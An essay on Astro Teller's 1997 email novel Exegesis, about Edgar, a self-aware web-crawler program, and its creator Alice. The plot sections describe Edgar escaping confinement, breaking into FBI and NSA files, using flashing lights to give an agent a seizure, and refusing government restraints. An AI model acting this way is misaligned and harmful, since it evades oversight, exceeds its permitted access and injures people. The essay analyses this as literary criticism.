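# Exegesis (1997), Astro Teller's novel in emails about a program that becomes self-aware

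## The book, its author and its starting point

*Exegesis* is a short novel by Astro Teller, told almost entirely in emails, about a computer program that becomes self-aware. Vintage Books published it in August 1997, while Teller was a doctoral student in artificial intelligence (AI) at Carnegie Mellon University. The title means the close reading and interpretation of a text. The story starts on Sunday 16 January 2000, when Alice Lu, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, receives an email with the subject "Hello". CLZ's catalogue entry for *Exegesis* (2016) reproduces the full message and its header. It was sent at 2:27 p.m. from an account named "edgar" on a Stanford machine, and its whole text is "Hello, Alice." Edgar is the program that Alice has been building.

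### Alice Lu and her program

Alice set out to build a practical tool. Kirkus Reviews (1997), which reviews books before publication, says it would browse the web, summarise what it found and return the result to its user in digestible form, as a sort of extension of the user's own brain. Publishers Weekly (1997) classes it as a kind of web crawler, a program that moves through web pages by itself and collects what it finds. The same review gives the full form of its name, EDGAR, as "Eager Discovery Gather And Retrieval".

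A crawler fetches a page, finds the links on it, fetches the pages they lead to, and repeats this for as long as its owner lets it run. The search engines of the 1990s indexed those pages for people to read. EDGAR was meant to do some of the reading itself. According to TV Tropes' page *exegesis*, a wiki entry that readers of the book wrote, the program was also supposed to use the data it gathered to get better at gathering more. This design doesn't require a mind, but it does include a goal with no natural stopping point, which the character in the novel keeps.

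Some readers in 1997 would have recognized the program's acronym, EDGAR, from the public database of company filings run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's securities markets. The database's name stands for Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval, and by 1996 American public companies had to file through it. The overlap suggests a deliberate reference, but it may be a coincidence. In an author interview on the website of his publisher, Penguin Random House, Teller gives three reasons for the novel's title but none for the program's name.

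According to Publishers Weekly, Alice has spent three years on the project when "a few minor modifications" turn EDGAR into Edgar, a curious and apparently self-aware being. The magazine uses EDGAR for the program as Alice designed it and Edgar for the character it becomes. A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Astro Teller* page also describes a few small changes to the code, after which the program starts talking to its maker. In the German publisher's blurb, which appears on Bookbot's *Astro Teller* page, Alice finds the cryptic email when she returns from the Christmas holidays.

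Alice does not know which of her changes made Edgar self-aware. According to Kirkus Reviews, she frantically tries and fails to program a second Edgar, which would prove that she had made the first. Teller deliberately left the cause unexplained, and told an interviewer that as a scientist he knew better than to try to predict the future of science.

Accounts of the book disagree about how far along Alice is in her studies. Kirkus Reviews describes her as an ambitious young doctoral candidate who coordinates the project, while TV Tropes says she is working towards a master's degree under a mentor, Dr. Liddle. Three years on one piece of software sounds more like a doctorate, but the wiki's contributors had read the finished book and seem sure of the detail, so "graduate student" is the safest description. Her surname also varies between sources, and Schweitzer's listing of the British *Exegesis*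 gives it as "Liu". The mentor's name looks like a joke, since Lewis Carroll wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* for a child named Alice Liddell, and one Goodreads reviewer enjoyed the book's nods to Carroll.

### Teller in 1997

Publishers Weekly gave Teller's age as 26, but the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Teller, Astro* (2022) gives his birth date as 29 May 1970, which would make him 27 by the time the book reached the shops. His given name is Eric, and Astro is a nickname. Both trade reviews introduced him as the grandson of Edward Teller, the physicist commonly called the father of the hydrogen bomb. Publishers Weekly remarked that the connection "tells you a lot about his debut novel", seemingly implying that a man from such a family would write about a dangerous invention. But Teller said in the interview that he had tried not to write any sort of cautionary tale.

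Teller talked about his family at length in an oral history for Voices of the Manhattan Project (2018). His grandfathers were Edward Teller and Gerard Debreu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, and his father was a philosopher of physics. His family took it for granted that he would earn a doctorate and wondered only which subject he would become a professor of. He spent five years at Stanford for his first two degrees, so he knew Alice's university well. Edward Teller was also there at the time, and his grandson would sit in his office and listen to him lecture for an hour on Hannibal or a piece of mathematics. Teller says he learned from him to respect stories, because a story can help people remember a complicated thought and pass it on, which is also what a novel of ideas is meant to do.

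Teller says in both interviews that he had always wanted to write. As an AI scientist, he was also disappointed with the artificial minds of Western literature, and he named HAL and Frankenstein's monster. HAL is the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the story, HAL came into operation on 12 January 1997, seven months before *Exegesis* appeared. Garfinkel (1997) marked the date in *Wired* by describing a machine that could think, talk, see, feel and "occasionally go berserk". Frankenstein's monster is the creature that a young scientist makes and then abandons in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Teller said that neither had ever had a full chance to be the protagonist of the story or to be fully inhuman. He felt "a hole in the classic creation-of-life stories" and wrote *Exegesis* to fill it.

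The complaint is a little hard on Shelley, whose creature narrates several chapters himself. But the creature wants company and affection, as humans do, so he fails Teller's second test more clearly than the first. HAL is closer to the opposite case. He is strange, and the audience mostly sees him from the point of view of the astronauts he is trying to kill. Meeting both demands is awkward for a novelist, because readers usually follow a protagonist by sharing the protagonist's feelings, and a fully inhuman mind might have few feelings they could share.

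Teller also had in mind the story of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his own statue, and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily raises a man's intelligence. He said that the book could also be read as an allegory of the second coming of Christ, and that the title is a deliberate pun, since many people hear "Exit Jesus" when "exegesis" is spoken aloud.

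### What a reader of 1997 knew

Email was ordinary in universities by 1997 and spreading fast through offices and homes. The web was a few years old, and people found their way around it with search engines such as AltaVista and Lycos, which ran on crawlers of the kind Alice builds. Lycos had begun in 1994 as a project at Carnegie Mellon, Teller's university. Google did not yet exist as a company. One Goodreads reviewer remembers the period as the days of newsgroups, when a megabyte was still a lot of memory. The reviewer places the book before "even The Web", which is slightly too early, since EDGAR's whole job was to browse the web, but the description conveys how small and clubby the internet still felt.

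Laboratories had nothing close to a program that could hold a conversation about itself. When the interviewer asked Teller for interesting AI projects, he picked some from Carnegie Mellon. A program called RALPH had steered a Ford minivan for 97 per cent of the highway drive from Washington, D.C. to San Diego, but it did not control the accelerator or the brake. INTERACT was meant to translate telephone calls between English and Hindi as people spoke, but it was still slow and had a limited vocabulary. Another project was a camera that recorded the distance to each point in a scene 30 times a second. Each system did one job, some only in part, whereas Alice's program in the novel goes from one job to general intelligence almost overnight.

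When *Exegesis* came out in 1997, the AI that most readers had heard of was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Unlike the program in the novel, it could not converse and gave no one reason to wonder whether it was self-aware. In May it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in a match in New York. The match can hardly have influenced the writing of the novel, because Kirkus Reviews had printed its review by the issue of 15 June. It did affect how people talked about the book, and an interviewer asked Teller what the victory meant. He ranked it among the most important events in computing since Charles Babbage's unfinished calculating engine, but as a culture shock he put it at "no more than a 4.5 on the Richter scale".

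### A novel in emails, and its editions

An epistolary novel tells its story through letters or other messages between its characters. The form was popular in the eighteenth century, and *Frankenstein* opens with an explorer's letters to his sister. With no narrator outside the characters, readers know only what the correspondents choose to write, in the order they write it, and have to guess what happens between messages. Email suits the form well because every message has a date, sender and subject line. Teller also chose it to restrict the reader to the same limited text that Edgar, the program, receives.

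Publishers Weekly called *Exegesis* the latest addition to a "burgeoning genre" of email novels, so the form was already familiar to the trade by the summer of 1997. Teller kept to it strictly. One Goodreads reviewer counted about four pages that are not emails, all at the very end. According to TV Tropes, the novel is presented as correspondence that Alice herself is releasing to the public as a book. The pages are not numbered, which annoyed the same Goodreads reviewer. Several other reviewers finished the book in about two hours.

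The first edition was a paperback original. Author Wars' record of the 1997 *Exegesis* lists 240 pages and a price of $11. Kirkus Reviews dates publication to 1 August, while booksellers' records, including Past Forward's *Exegesis*, have 19 August. The book came out in Vintage Contemporaries, a line of literary paperbacks, so the publisher was presenting it as general fiction. According to Publishers Weekly, it was the first original work in that series for eight years. The launch included an author tour and a website, and the Book-of-the-Month Club and the Quality Paperback Book Club made the book a featured selection. In October Teller discussed the novel and whether computers might one day become self-aware on the programme NightTalk (1997). The following January the library magazine *Booklist* included the novel among its editors' choices of adult books for younger readers.

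Penguin published the British edition on 25 June 1998. The German edition is titled *Hello, Alice*, after the novel's first line. Schweitzer's listing has a November 1999 paperback from the Munich publisher dtv, subtitled "e-mail-Roman" (email novel). Creative Nonfiction's note on Astro Teller also mentions Japanese, Greek, Italian, Danish and Dutch translations, and FictionDB's entry for *Exegesis* dates the American ebook to January 2012.

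It is unclear how well *Exegesis* sold. In 2018 Teller remembered it as "fairly successful", enough that he considered becoming a novelist before he went into business. A hostile review on the complete review, a book criticism website, reports that the local bookstore was selling copies for a dollar each. Both accounts could be true, since a paperback with a large first printing can sell fairly well and still end up discounted.

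### The plot in brief

Alice cuts Edgar off from the web and keeps him to herself while she tries, and fails, to work out how she made him. He escapes and reads everything electronic he can reach, including secret government files, until the National Security Agency (NSA) captures him and isolates him in a military computer. According to Kirkus Reviews, he smuggles emails out to Alice from there. By the end, according to TV Tropes, two of the three copies of Edgar have destroyed themselves, including the one writing to Alice, which would not accept the government's restraints, and the third may still be at large.

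## A mind that knows the world only through text

Teller's decision to write in emails started from his objection to how people imagine an intelligent program. In the interview with Penguin Random House, he said that HAL, Arthur C. Clarke's computer, had shaped the popular idea, and that people wrongly assume such a program would experience the world much as they do. Edgar cannot see images or hear sounds, but he can take in symbols, process them and answer with more symbols, such as the letters, digits and punctuation of an ASCII email. Since Edgar gets no description of his surroundings, Teller gave readers none either, so that they would feel the limits within which Edgar has to learn and grow.

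### What an email leaves out

The early messages contain emoticons and other small pictures made of punctuation, and Edgar can't make sense of them. Tokizane (2016) mentions this only in passing in *Epistolarity of Email*, a study of seven books that use email, but it illustrates Teller's point well. Edgar receives every character of a smiley but misses the face, because a colon and a bracket look like a smile only to somebody who has seen one.

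Teller can restrict readers to the kind of message Edgar gets, but he can't make them read it as Edgar would. Zuzanna Pusz, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2025, liked having to fill in the blanks and wrote that a reader could see no more than the AI did. That is true of the text itself, but human readers fill the blanks with remembered rooms, voices, smiles and tired faces, and Edgar has no such memories. He has also read far more than any reader of the novel. Besides the web, he has Grolier's encyclopaedia and the complete works of Shakespeare, which, according to Kirkus Reviews, Alice gives him on CD to keep him occupied while he is offline.

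Miri Gifford, another Goodreads reviewer, never felt the gravity of Alice's situation strongly enough to understand her reactions. She suspected that the lack of context outside the emails was the reason.

The form works better as a source of doubt about who is writing. A reviewer who goes by Faust Arp finished the book unable to tell whether the NSA had written some of the messages Alice received. The reviewer skimmed the subject lines and writing style for clues and studied the agency's final report, but found nothing. Alice has the same problem, because an email header shows only which account a message came from, and someone else could control that account. Edgar would have this problem too if somebody wrote to him as Alice.

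### Why Teller called it *Exegesis*

Teller chose the title mainly because Edgar "lives his entire life through a process of exegesis". Edgar encounters the world as text and has to find whatever meaning he can in it. The word usually refers to the study of scripture, where the interpreter likewise cannot question the writers or observe the events.

Teller wrote the novel as a commentary on older tales of "other intelligences", and he told Penguin Random House that the title was a hint to look for them. Its pun on "Exit Jesus" points to one. Edgar has picked up some of these stories himself. According to TV Tropes, he uses HAL as his alias on some internet forums, where people would presumably take him for a human making a joke.

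The epigraph is a line from *Julius Caesar*, "Speak to me what thou art", which Brutus says to Caesar's ghost. The play is on the Shakespeare disc, so Edgar could have looked up the scene. Tokizane treats the line as the novel's central question, put to a program instead of a ghost. In the play, the ghost replies, "Thy evil spirit, Brutus", which makes Edgar sound like a punishment for his maker. Teller perhaps wanted only the question, because he described Edgar in the interview as a blameless creature.

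### The argument from having no body

Teller reasoned in the interview that a program has no body unless somebody puts it in a robot, so it can exchange thoughts with the world but gets nothing from touch, taste, sight or any other sense. He was confident that any consciousness that grew up this way, mechanical or not, would feel very differently from us about many aspects of life. He added that AI researchers want machines that perceive, reason, act and learn at least as well as people, and that they don't have to copy the human brain to get them. He therefore saw little reason to expect machines to become more human as they became more intelligent. He compared them to aeroplanes, which are not mechanical birds but fly in their own "equally valid way".

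The argument depends mostly on the claim about feeling, which Teller states as a conviction without trying to prove it. The claim is plausible enough, since much of what people care about begins with the body, including pain, food, sleep, sex and growing old, and a mind with none of these might well have different priorities.

Teller's premise requires that text alone can supply meaning, or at least enough of it for Edgar to function. A sceptic could object that Edgar shouldn't be able to understand anything at all. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols and never to a thing in the world. On this view, Edgar could become very good at arranging words without knowing what any of them meant. Language models have since made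 Teller's premise easier to believe, as far as behaviour goes.

The comparison with aeroplanes may also understate how much Edgar resembles people. Engineers did not make the aeroplane out of birds, but nearly everything Edgar knows about the world comes from people's writing, which is full of descriptions of bodies and the hopes and fears that go with having one. A mind that learned only from such writing might turn out more like us than one that learned from a camera and a pair of wheels.

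Edgar's first attempts to contact people support Teller's view, though. Tokizane describes how he gets himself an email account and, before he approaches Alice, writes to newsgroups in alphabetical order to ask for information. He then quotes Alice all the mail he has received so far, and she answers on 21 January, "No human could be so clueless!" Alphabetical order is a rational way to work through a list if every source is equally useful and nobody minds being asked. A person would know that people do mind, probably from having seen their faces. TV Tropes also says that his early efforts to join forums went badly, and it describes his morality as centred entirely on his programming to gather information, which would mean that he got his vocabulary from people but not his priorities.

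### What Edgar is, and whether he counts

Unlike HAL, who had a ship, a voice and a red camera eye, Edgar has only his messages, and he moves between machines and accounts. Tokizane argues that he not only expresses himself through email but exists *as* email, and calls him "Edgar the Email". The device that shows his words could fail without killing him. Tokizane finds this frightening and places the novel among stories of ghosts in the postal system, with Kafka's letters as the model. Teller, by contrast, wanted readers to imagine themselves in Edgar's position. The two readings are compatible, because a mind that Alice cannot see may find her equally hard to make out.

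On 6 February, three weeks after his first hello, Edgar refuses to give Alice back his code and tells her, "My corpus belongs to me, not to you." *Corpus* is Latin for body, and linguists use it to mean a collection of texts. Edgar has no other kind of body, so both meanings fit. Tokizane asks where this corpus is, and there is no good answer, because a program, unlike a human body, can be copied and moved. Edgar's claim to own it is also shaky. At one point Alice demands of him, "Who created who?" She wrote the original code, and other people wrote most of the text he has collected.

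According to TV Tropes, Alice and Edgar argue a great deal early in the novel about how much a non-human should count morally. Email makes the debate oddly fair, because from the screen alone Alice has the same kind of evidence about Edgar as she would have about a stranger in another city. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed using typed conversation to judge whether a machine could think, so that its looks and voice could not influence the judge. Alice is in roughly the judge's position, except that she already knows she is writing to a program.

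But Turing was asking about thinking, and Edgar's moral claim seems to depend at least partly on whether he feels anything, which a conversation may not be able to settle. Teller admitted to his interviewer that he could not describe a test that would show whether he himself was conscious. Alice could reasonably doubt that Edgar has feelings, but if she demanded proof, she would be asking for something no human can supply.

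### A reader who approves of every story

In one set of emails, Alice explains tragedy and comedy to Edgar. A program could sort most of Shakespeare's plays without help by checking whether they end in deaths or weddings, but it is harder to learn from the text alone why people would pay to see tragedies.

Publishers Weekly quotes Edgar as perceiving the world "as a set of narratives" and approving of all of them. That perception follows from how he learns. On Alice's discs, an encyclopaedia article about Julius Caesar and a play about him would both reach Edgar as words about a murder in Rome. People can tell records from drama partly because they have sat in a theatre. Edgar has to learn which texts people treat as factual by reading other texts. He probably approves of every narrative because his main purpose is to get information, and even an account that contradicts the last one gives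 him more.

Edgar is very hard to argue with about right and wrong. Suppose Alice tells him that it is wrong to read other people's private files. If he disagreed, as an ordinary opponent would, she could look for a principle they shared or show him that two of his beliefs conflicted. But Edgar can approve of her account, approve equally of one in which keeping secrets is the real wrong, and carry on reading. Pointing out that the two accounts conflict does no good, because he never agreed to choose between them.

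Edgar may not quite be "the ultimate relativist", as the magazine calls him. A moral relativist holds that judgements are right or wrong only relative to some standpoint. Edgar may hold a weaker position, in which he is glad to have every view available and has no opinion on which is true. Welcoming every view doesn't help him choose between actions. He cannot both open a file and leave it closed, and in practice he chooses according to his appetite for information.

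He also doesn't approve of everything. Publishers Weekly describes the government officials as set on moulding him to their single narrative, and he resists them. He could defend this as consistent, because somebody who values all narratives has to oppose a rule that allows only one. Tolerant people say much the same about intolerance. But giving that reason would commit him to a principle, and Alice could then argue with him about it.

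### Does Edgar sound too human?

Late in the book Edgar writes, in a message that Faust Arp quotes on Goodreads: "I believe that I am sad. I am happy to be sad." He adds that he loves the paradox, and asks Alice whether she believes in resurrection. The passage is hard to reconcile with Teller's hope for a protagonist who could be fully inhuman, since sadness and the enjoyment of it are about as human as subjects get.

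Still, one might expect this from a mind made out of human writing. Edgar has read the tragedies, and Alice has explained tragedy to him, so the idea that people take pleasure in sorrow would not be new to him. The opening words are also slightly off, because people in distress don't usually say that they *believe* they are sad, as if they had concluded it from evidence. Edgar seems to be interpreting himself the way he interprets everything else.

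This second reading fits the book better, but if Edgar would write such a line whether or not he felt anything, Alice can't learn from it what he feels, and readers who were moved by it may have been moved by a good imitation. The reading also weakens Teller's prediction, because a mind could be very unlike ours and still sound like us in text, the only medium it has. An unsigned description of the novel on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap praises Edgar as familiar because of his human programming but alien in how he perceives and thinks. The SF Encyclopedia judges that he and Alice achieve a better rapport than Frankenstein and his monster did.

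Critics at the complete review gave the novel a D, calling it "a decent idea, weakly realized" and faulting its science. They found most of the dialogue wooden. They said they could have forgiven this in a novel of ideas, but that Teller had also simplified the ideas until they no longer stood up to scientific scrutiny. The PaperBackSwap description, by contrast, credits him with avoiding "the usual simplifications".

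Edgar has some excuse for stiff prose, since he is new to the language and improves as he goes, but Alice does not. Miri Gifford thought Alice seemed to be written by someone who didn't know the field and was guessing from research, which is a surprising criticism because Teller was a doctoral student in AI.

Teller had partly answered the complaint about the science before it appeared, by saying that the novel was not meant to be scientifically prophetic. That is a fair defence of leaving Edgar's awakening unexplained, since a made-up mechanism would have dated quickly and given critics more to object to. The defence doesn't cover what happens next, when a program built to summarise web pages learns within days to hold a conversation. Readers can follow Edgar's progress from message to message, and one on Goodreads enjoyed doing so, but they never learn how he comes to understand what the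 symbols mean, even though the title refers to interpreting texts.

Publishers Weekly thought Richard Powers had treated the relation between creator and creature far better in *Galatea 2.2* (1995), in which a novelist trains a neural network called Helen on English literature. In her last piece of writing, Helen dwells on what people can do and she can't, such as hear music and hold things. Teller's argument suggests instead that a mind that never had senses might not think to miss them.

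## How Alice and the government try to control Edgar

### Alice takes Edgar offline

Alice is sure the first email is a practical joke, according to Rodeworks' *The Thinking Computer* (2005), a blog post on two novels about self-aware computers. Meanwhile, Edgar makes a nuisance of himself on newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. Callaway's *Teller pens tale of electronic creature* (1997), a review and interview for the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily*, mentions groups on Bigfoot research and Albanian culture.

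Once she is convinced, Alice cuts Edgar's connection to the internet. Callaway attributes her attempts to restrain him to caution, and some caution would be justified with a program that pesters strangers. But Rodeworks says she fears others will take the glory before she has documented her work. Kirkus Reviews says she is hurrying to protect her claim to the "tao of computer science", and the SF Encyclopedia says she wants the intellectual property rights. Her worry is reasonable, because a rival who got hold of Edgar could claim to have written him, and Alice couldn't explain how she had written him.

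Alice tries to build a second Edgar to prove that she created the first. Copying the running program would show only that she had it, so she needs to start from her own code and reach the same result by steps she can write down. She never manages it, and the Rodeworks blogger concluded that some random combination of elements had given Edgar his spark. If she can't tell which lines of code made Edgar a mind, she also can't tell which ones to change to make him safer.

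While Alice works, Edgar has only the encyclopaedia and the Shakespeare to read. He reads at machine speed, so he would finish both quickly, and after that she has nothing else to offer him.

### Edgar gets back online

Edgar gets out by making the computer beep, which according to TV Tropes he does deliberately to regain internet access. Rodeworks adds that a technician reconnects him late at night. Alice's barrier could stop Edgar by himself, but it didn't prevent someone else from reconnecting him. He then moves to another machine, beyond Alice's control. He presumably takes his code with him, because by 6 February Alice is asking for it back.

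Edgar explains to Alice, in a passage Callaway quotes, that she had been depriving him of information. "You had become an obstacle," he writes. "You have been surmounted." He adds a smiley, apparently having learned about emoticons since his first messages.

The note is funny, and Callaway plainly enjoyed it. In it, Edgar treats Alice as an obstacle that is no longer in his way. He doesn't accuse her of selfishness or claim that she had no right to hold him, and he would probably have written the same thing if she had disconnected him purely to protect the public.

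### The rule about locked information

On the web again, Edgar reads everything he can find and works out a rule for what to read next, which Publishers Weekly quotes as "inaccessible information is more valuable than accessible information." Following this rule, he gets into FBI personnel files and other top-secret sites. A summary on BookWyrm, a book-reviewing network, also mentions the databanks of the NSA, the agency that later catches him.

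It makes sense for Edgar to seek out locked files. To get better at gathering information, he needs a way to rank what he hasn't read. Once he has read enough web pages, the next one mostly repeats the others, whereas a locked file may well contain something he can't get anywhere else. The lock is also evidence that the file is valuable, because people seldom protect something worthless. Investigative reporters reason similarly about documents that an official doesn't want them to see.

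A reporter would also ask who might get hurt, which Edgar's ranking leaves out. Edgar takes a locked file as a sign that its contents may matter, but ignores the owner's wish to keep him out. By his rule, the harder people try to keep him out of a file, the more he should want to read it. The rule can also mislead him about a file's value. Much of a personnel file is presumably pay grades and sick leave, which an employer keeps private to protect employees and which would teach Edgar very little.

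Alice first tried to control Edgar by cutting the cable, which made the entire web inaccessible to him. If he already believed while he was offline that inaccessible information was more valuable, this was bound to go badly, because it made the web more valuable to him.

Edgar doesn't need malice or a new goal to open locked files. Summarising web pages is about as harmless a job as a program could have, and Alice probably never thought to tell it to leave locked files alone. An ordinary crawler couldn't have opened them. Only that inability had kept the program out, so when Edgar became more capable, it had no rule against opening them.

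### The NSA's turn

The NSA captures Edgar and isolates him in a military computer. It has a stronger case for confining him than Alice had, because an intruder who has read secret files and can move between machines is dangerous even if he is only curious. He might repeat what he has read to anybody who asks. But the agency uses the same method as Alice, with better equipment, and it also fails to isolate him completely. Edgar gets emails out to Alice, which Kirkus Reviews says raise questions of human will, morality and justice.

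According to TV Tropes, Edgar also deliberately uses flashing lights during this period to give an agent a seizure. He knows about bodies only from reading, so it is hard to say how well he understands what he is doing to the agent, beyond knowing how to cause the seizure.

Edgar's captivity harms both him and Alice, who each begin to lose their sanity, according to TV Tropes. Alice is under investigation herself and swears more and more in her emails. She drops out of ordinary life, and by the end she is apparently living in squalor. She had locked Edgar up to protect her claim, but now she tries to free him, and when she learns that he plans to destroy himself, she tells him she loves him. Callaway's review quotes Edgar's remark that every human he has dealt with "has an imperfect self-model", which fits Alice well. Kirkus Reviews says she grows increasingly confused about who she is as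 a scientist, and she herself may not know when her ambition turned into attachment.

Several readers on Goodreads thought that the novel's real subject was a double standard. Miri Gifford found it an intriguing thought experiment about the double standard that people need once "safety" is their highest goal. Another reviewer, Meagan, also saw the double standard but felt that Teller belabored it with no subtlety, like a beginner in philosophy. The most obvious example is that the NSA's job is to read other people's private messages, yet it imprisons Edgar for reading its own. The agency answers to courts and Congress, at least in principle, and Edgar answers to nobody, which weakens the comparison. His imprisonment is harder to defend, because a human who broke into FBI files would get a lawyer and a trial.

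Publishers Weekly thought the story was well told, but complained that Teller had turned a promising tale of an awakening self into a "hackneyed struggle" between Edgar and the "evil feds". The plot broadly fits that description, though one agent is sympathetic enough to leak some of the case files to Alice. Teller also gives the government some justification. The Complete Review, which disliked nearly everything else about the novel, noted that he raises the possibility that Edgar's survival is "not such a great idea".

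### Why Edgar destroys himself

The government wants Edgar to accept restraints on his behaviour. According to TV Tropes, he nearly accepts them, then decides that this would be a fate worse than death and destroys himself. His last message to Alice, "Goodbye, Alice", echoes his first.

Publishers Weekly calls the plot a familiar one about "a computer exercising its free will". Edgar wants freedom, though in a fairly narrow sense. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. Edgar's word "obstacle" fits this definition, since he wants nobody to stand between him and information. Alice wrote that want into a search tool, and Edgar doesn't seem to ask where it came from.

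In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a willing addict, a man who craves a drug and is glad to crave it. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, because he would take the drug even if he disapproved of the craving. For most of the book, Edgar seems to be in the same position with information. The exception is his death. His appetite for information doesn't easily explain why he would choose to stop existing, since he could then read nothing more. By that point he seems to value being his own master more than getting new information.

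Edgar may also have thought that he would not survive being restrained. A human prisoner can obey the guards and still disagree with them in private, but restraints on a program could change the code that determines what it wants. Publishers Weekly describes the officials as trying to mould him to their own narrative. If the restraints worked this way, the program that came out of the military computer would have had Edgar's name and memories but been content to work for the NSA. He could reasonably have thought that worse than leaving nothing behind.

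That is the best argument for Edgar's decision, but people accept limits all the time without becoming someone else. Alice is still Alice even though the law forbids her to open her neighbours' post. If the government wanted only a promise like that, Edgar mistook an ordinary condition of living among other people for the end of himself. He was also isolated, deprived of the one thing he cared about and possibly going mad, so his last choice may not have been his considered view. Gifford, who had reservations about much of the book, particularly liked that choice.

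Edgar may not have died, since one of his three copies may still be at large. In a message that Faust Arp quotes on Goodreads, Edgar tells Alice, "I will return if some aspect of me remains free." If he thought of the third copy as himself, destroying the captive one was more an escape than a suicide.

It isn't clear that he would have been right. Two copies of a program start out identical but then have different experiences. Unless the copies kept in touch, the survivor would know nothing of the imprisonment, the seizure or Alice's declaration of love. It would have Edgar's code and his memories up to the split, and as good a claim to be Edgar as the dead copy had at that point. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that in cases like this there may be no further fact about which one is "really" the same person, and that what matters is how much of the mental life continues. On that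 view, the answer depends on who is asking. For the NSA, the third copy is Edgar, because it would presumably follow the same rule about locked files. Alice, though, has lost the only copy that remembers her last few weeks of email, and Edgar promised only that "some aspect" of him would survive.

### Teller's case for better parenting

Teller told Penguin Random House that the book was the opposite of a monster story about a scientist's hubris, though some people would read it that way. He considered Edgar blameless, whatever "the xenophobes" felt, and thought Alice had been right to create him and went wrong only in how she "shepherded" him. If the novel had a moral, he said, it would be that a scientist, like a parent, can't answer for everything that follows from what she produces, but has "some responsibility to provide what structure she can" so that the results tend towards the good.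 An unsigned description of the book on PaperBackSwap similarly presents Alice as trying to be a good parent more than playing God.

Alice's first weeks with Edgar support the criticism of her. She was rude to him, as Gifford noticed, and she set the first limit for the good of her career. Edgar had no other experience of limits, so he could easily have concluded that people impose them for their own benefit. Alice might have done better to explain why strangers object to his messages, or to offer him a steady supply of reading in exchange for a promise to leave certain things alone.

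This may not have been enough. According to TV Tropes, Edgar will let no one control or limit what he does. Structure for a child consists largely of limits, such as bedtimes and rules about hitting, so Teller is recommending what his character refuses. Edgar nearly accepts limits at the end, which is some evidence that he could have learned to live with a few. But he came that close only when imprisoned, so his willingness to sign is little evidence of what kindness would have achieved.

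The comparison with a parent also fits Alice badly in two ways. Children grow up slowly and need their parents' affection and food, which gives parents years of influence. Edgar escapes within about three weeks and needs Alice for very little. Alice also chose Edgar's basic drives, which parents can't do for their children. An open-ended drive to gather information was sensible for a search tool, and no one could blame her for failing to foresee a mind. But some of what went wrong was therefore in place before there was a mind to guide.

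Calling Edgar "blameless" is harder to defend. Teller told Callaway that Edgar's lack of perception gives him a lot of difficulty telling right from wrong. That would excuse him as it would a toddler, and it may excuse the newsgroups and even the FBI files, but it is a weaker excuse for the seizure. If Edgar can't tell right from wrong, better guidance from Alice would also have been less likely to succeed. The novel gives good reason to think that she made things worse, but much less reason to think that someone else could have made them safe.

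### Frankenstein, Pygmalion and "Exit Jesus"

Teller said that people who called the book a modern retelling of *Frankenstein* were "not wrong", though he thought it was more than that. He left clues for these readers, such as having Edgar post to a newsgroup called alt.medical.ingolstadt. Teller pointed out to Callaway that Ingolstadt is the town where Frankenstein makes his creature.

The plot of Exegesis also resembles that of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein. Shelley's creature demands a mate, and Frankenstein begins making one but then tears it apart. Alice begins a second Edgar, as proof for herself rather than company for him, but can't finish it. At the end of Shelley's novel, the creature promises to burn himself to death and drifts into the dark on a raft of ice, so readers never see him die. The third copy leaves Edgar's fate similarly open. A Goodreads reviewer named Emily found some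 of the parallels obvious and others a stretch.

Exegesis differs from Frankenstein most in how the maker behaves. Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night it wakes, while Alice holds on to hers too tightly. The SF Encyclopedia calls Frankenstein morally defective and says Alice and Edgar have the better rapport, which seems right, if only because they keep writing to each other. Their closeness also makes it harder to read the novel as a simple lesson about neglect, since Edgar gets a great deal of Alice's attention and still breaks into the FBI.

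The love story comes from Pygmalion. Oancea (2025), writing about artificial beings in literature generally, observes that authors describe Pygmalion's and Frankenstein's feelings as their creations come to life in very similar terms, although the two men are very different. Alice's story resembles both. When her mother nags her to marry, she says that she is seeing someone named Edgar. She says it to end the conversation, but it turns out to be fairly close to the truth. Unlike Pygmalion, who loves a silent statue before it wakes, she falls for somebody who already argues with her and doesn't want to be kept. Gifford objected to Alice using "the 'l' word", and another Goodreads reviewer, Venice, wasn't convinced that there was any romance in the story.

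Teller's third model is the life of Christ, which he called "our culture's dominant story of a non-human intelligence". He asked Callaway's readers to suppose that God wanted to give people another chance to learn from somebody, and that this time the divine spark landed in a computer program instead of a womb. The ending fits this fairly well. The authorities seize Edgar, he dies after speaking of returning, and the woman who loved him publishes his words. His question to Alice about resurrection and the pun on "Exit Jesus" make the parallel obvious.

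Edgar's character fits the comparison with Jesus less well. In the Gospels, Jesus prays on the night of his arrest for his father's will to be done rather than his own, and Christians believe he died for other people. Edgar refuses to submit to anyone and dies to avoid it. It is also unclear what people were supposed to learn from him, unless they were meant to learn from how they treated him.

*Exegesis* draws on so many old stories that some reviewers knew where the plot was going. Kirkus Reviews called it a "playful Frankenstein remake" and found it clever and entertaining "if rather predictable". Publishers Weekly was harsher and preferred Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2*. Both novels end with the program shutting itself down, but Helen, the program in Powers's novel, isn't being hunted as Edgar is. She decides that she doesn't want to stay after her teacher finally lets her read about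 the cruelty that the great books had left out.

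## Teller's forecasts and his work at X

In 1997, an interviewer at Penguin Random House asked Teller how soon people could expect to meet Edgar in real life. Teller said it could be tomorrow and might be never, then made two forecasts. He gave a better than 50 per cent chance that "some cousin of Edgar's" would appear in 15 to 30 years, between 2012 and 2027. He also expected a real artificial intelligence in about 20 to 25 years, roughly 2017 to 2022, provided people were willing to call the Model T a car and the Wright brothers' glider an aeroplane.

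In both forecasts, Teller was predicting a program that would seem just like Edgar in its behaviour. He wouldn't guess when a program might feel as Edgar does, because he knew of no way to check.

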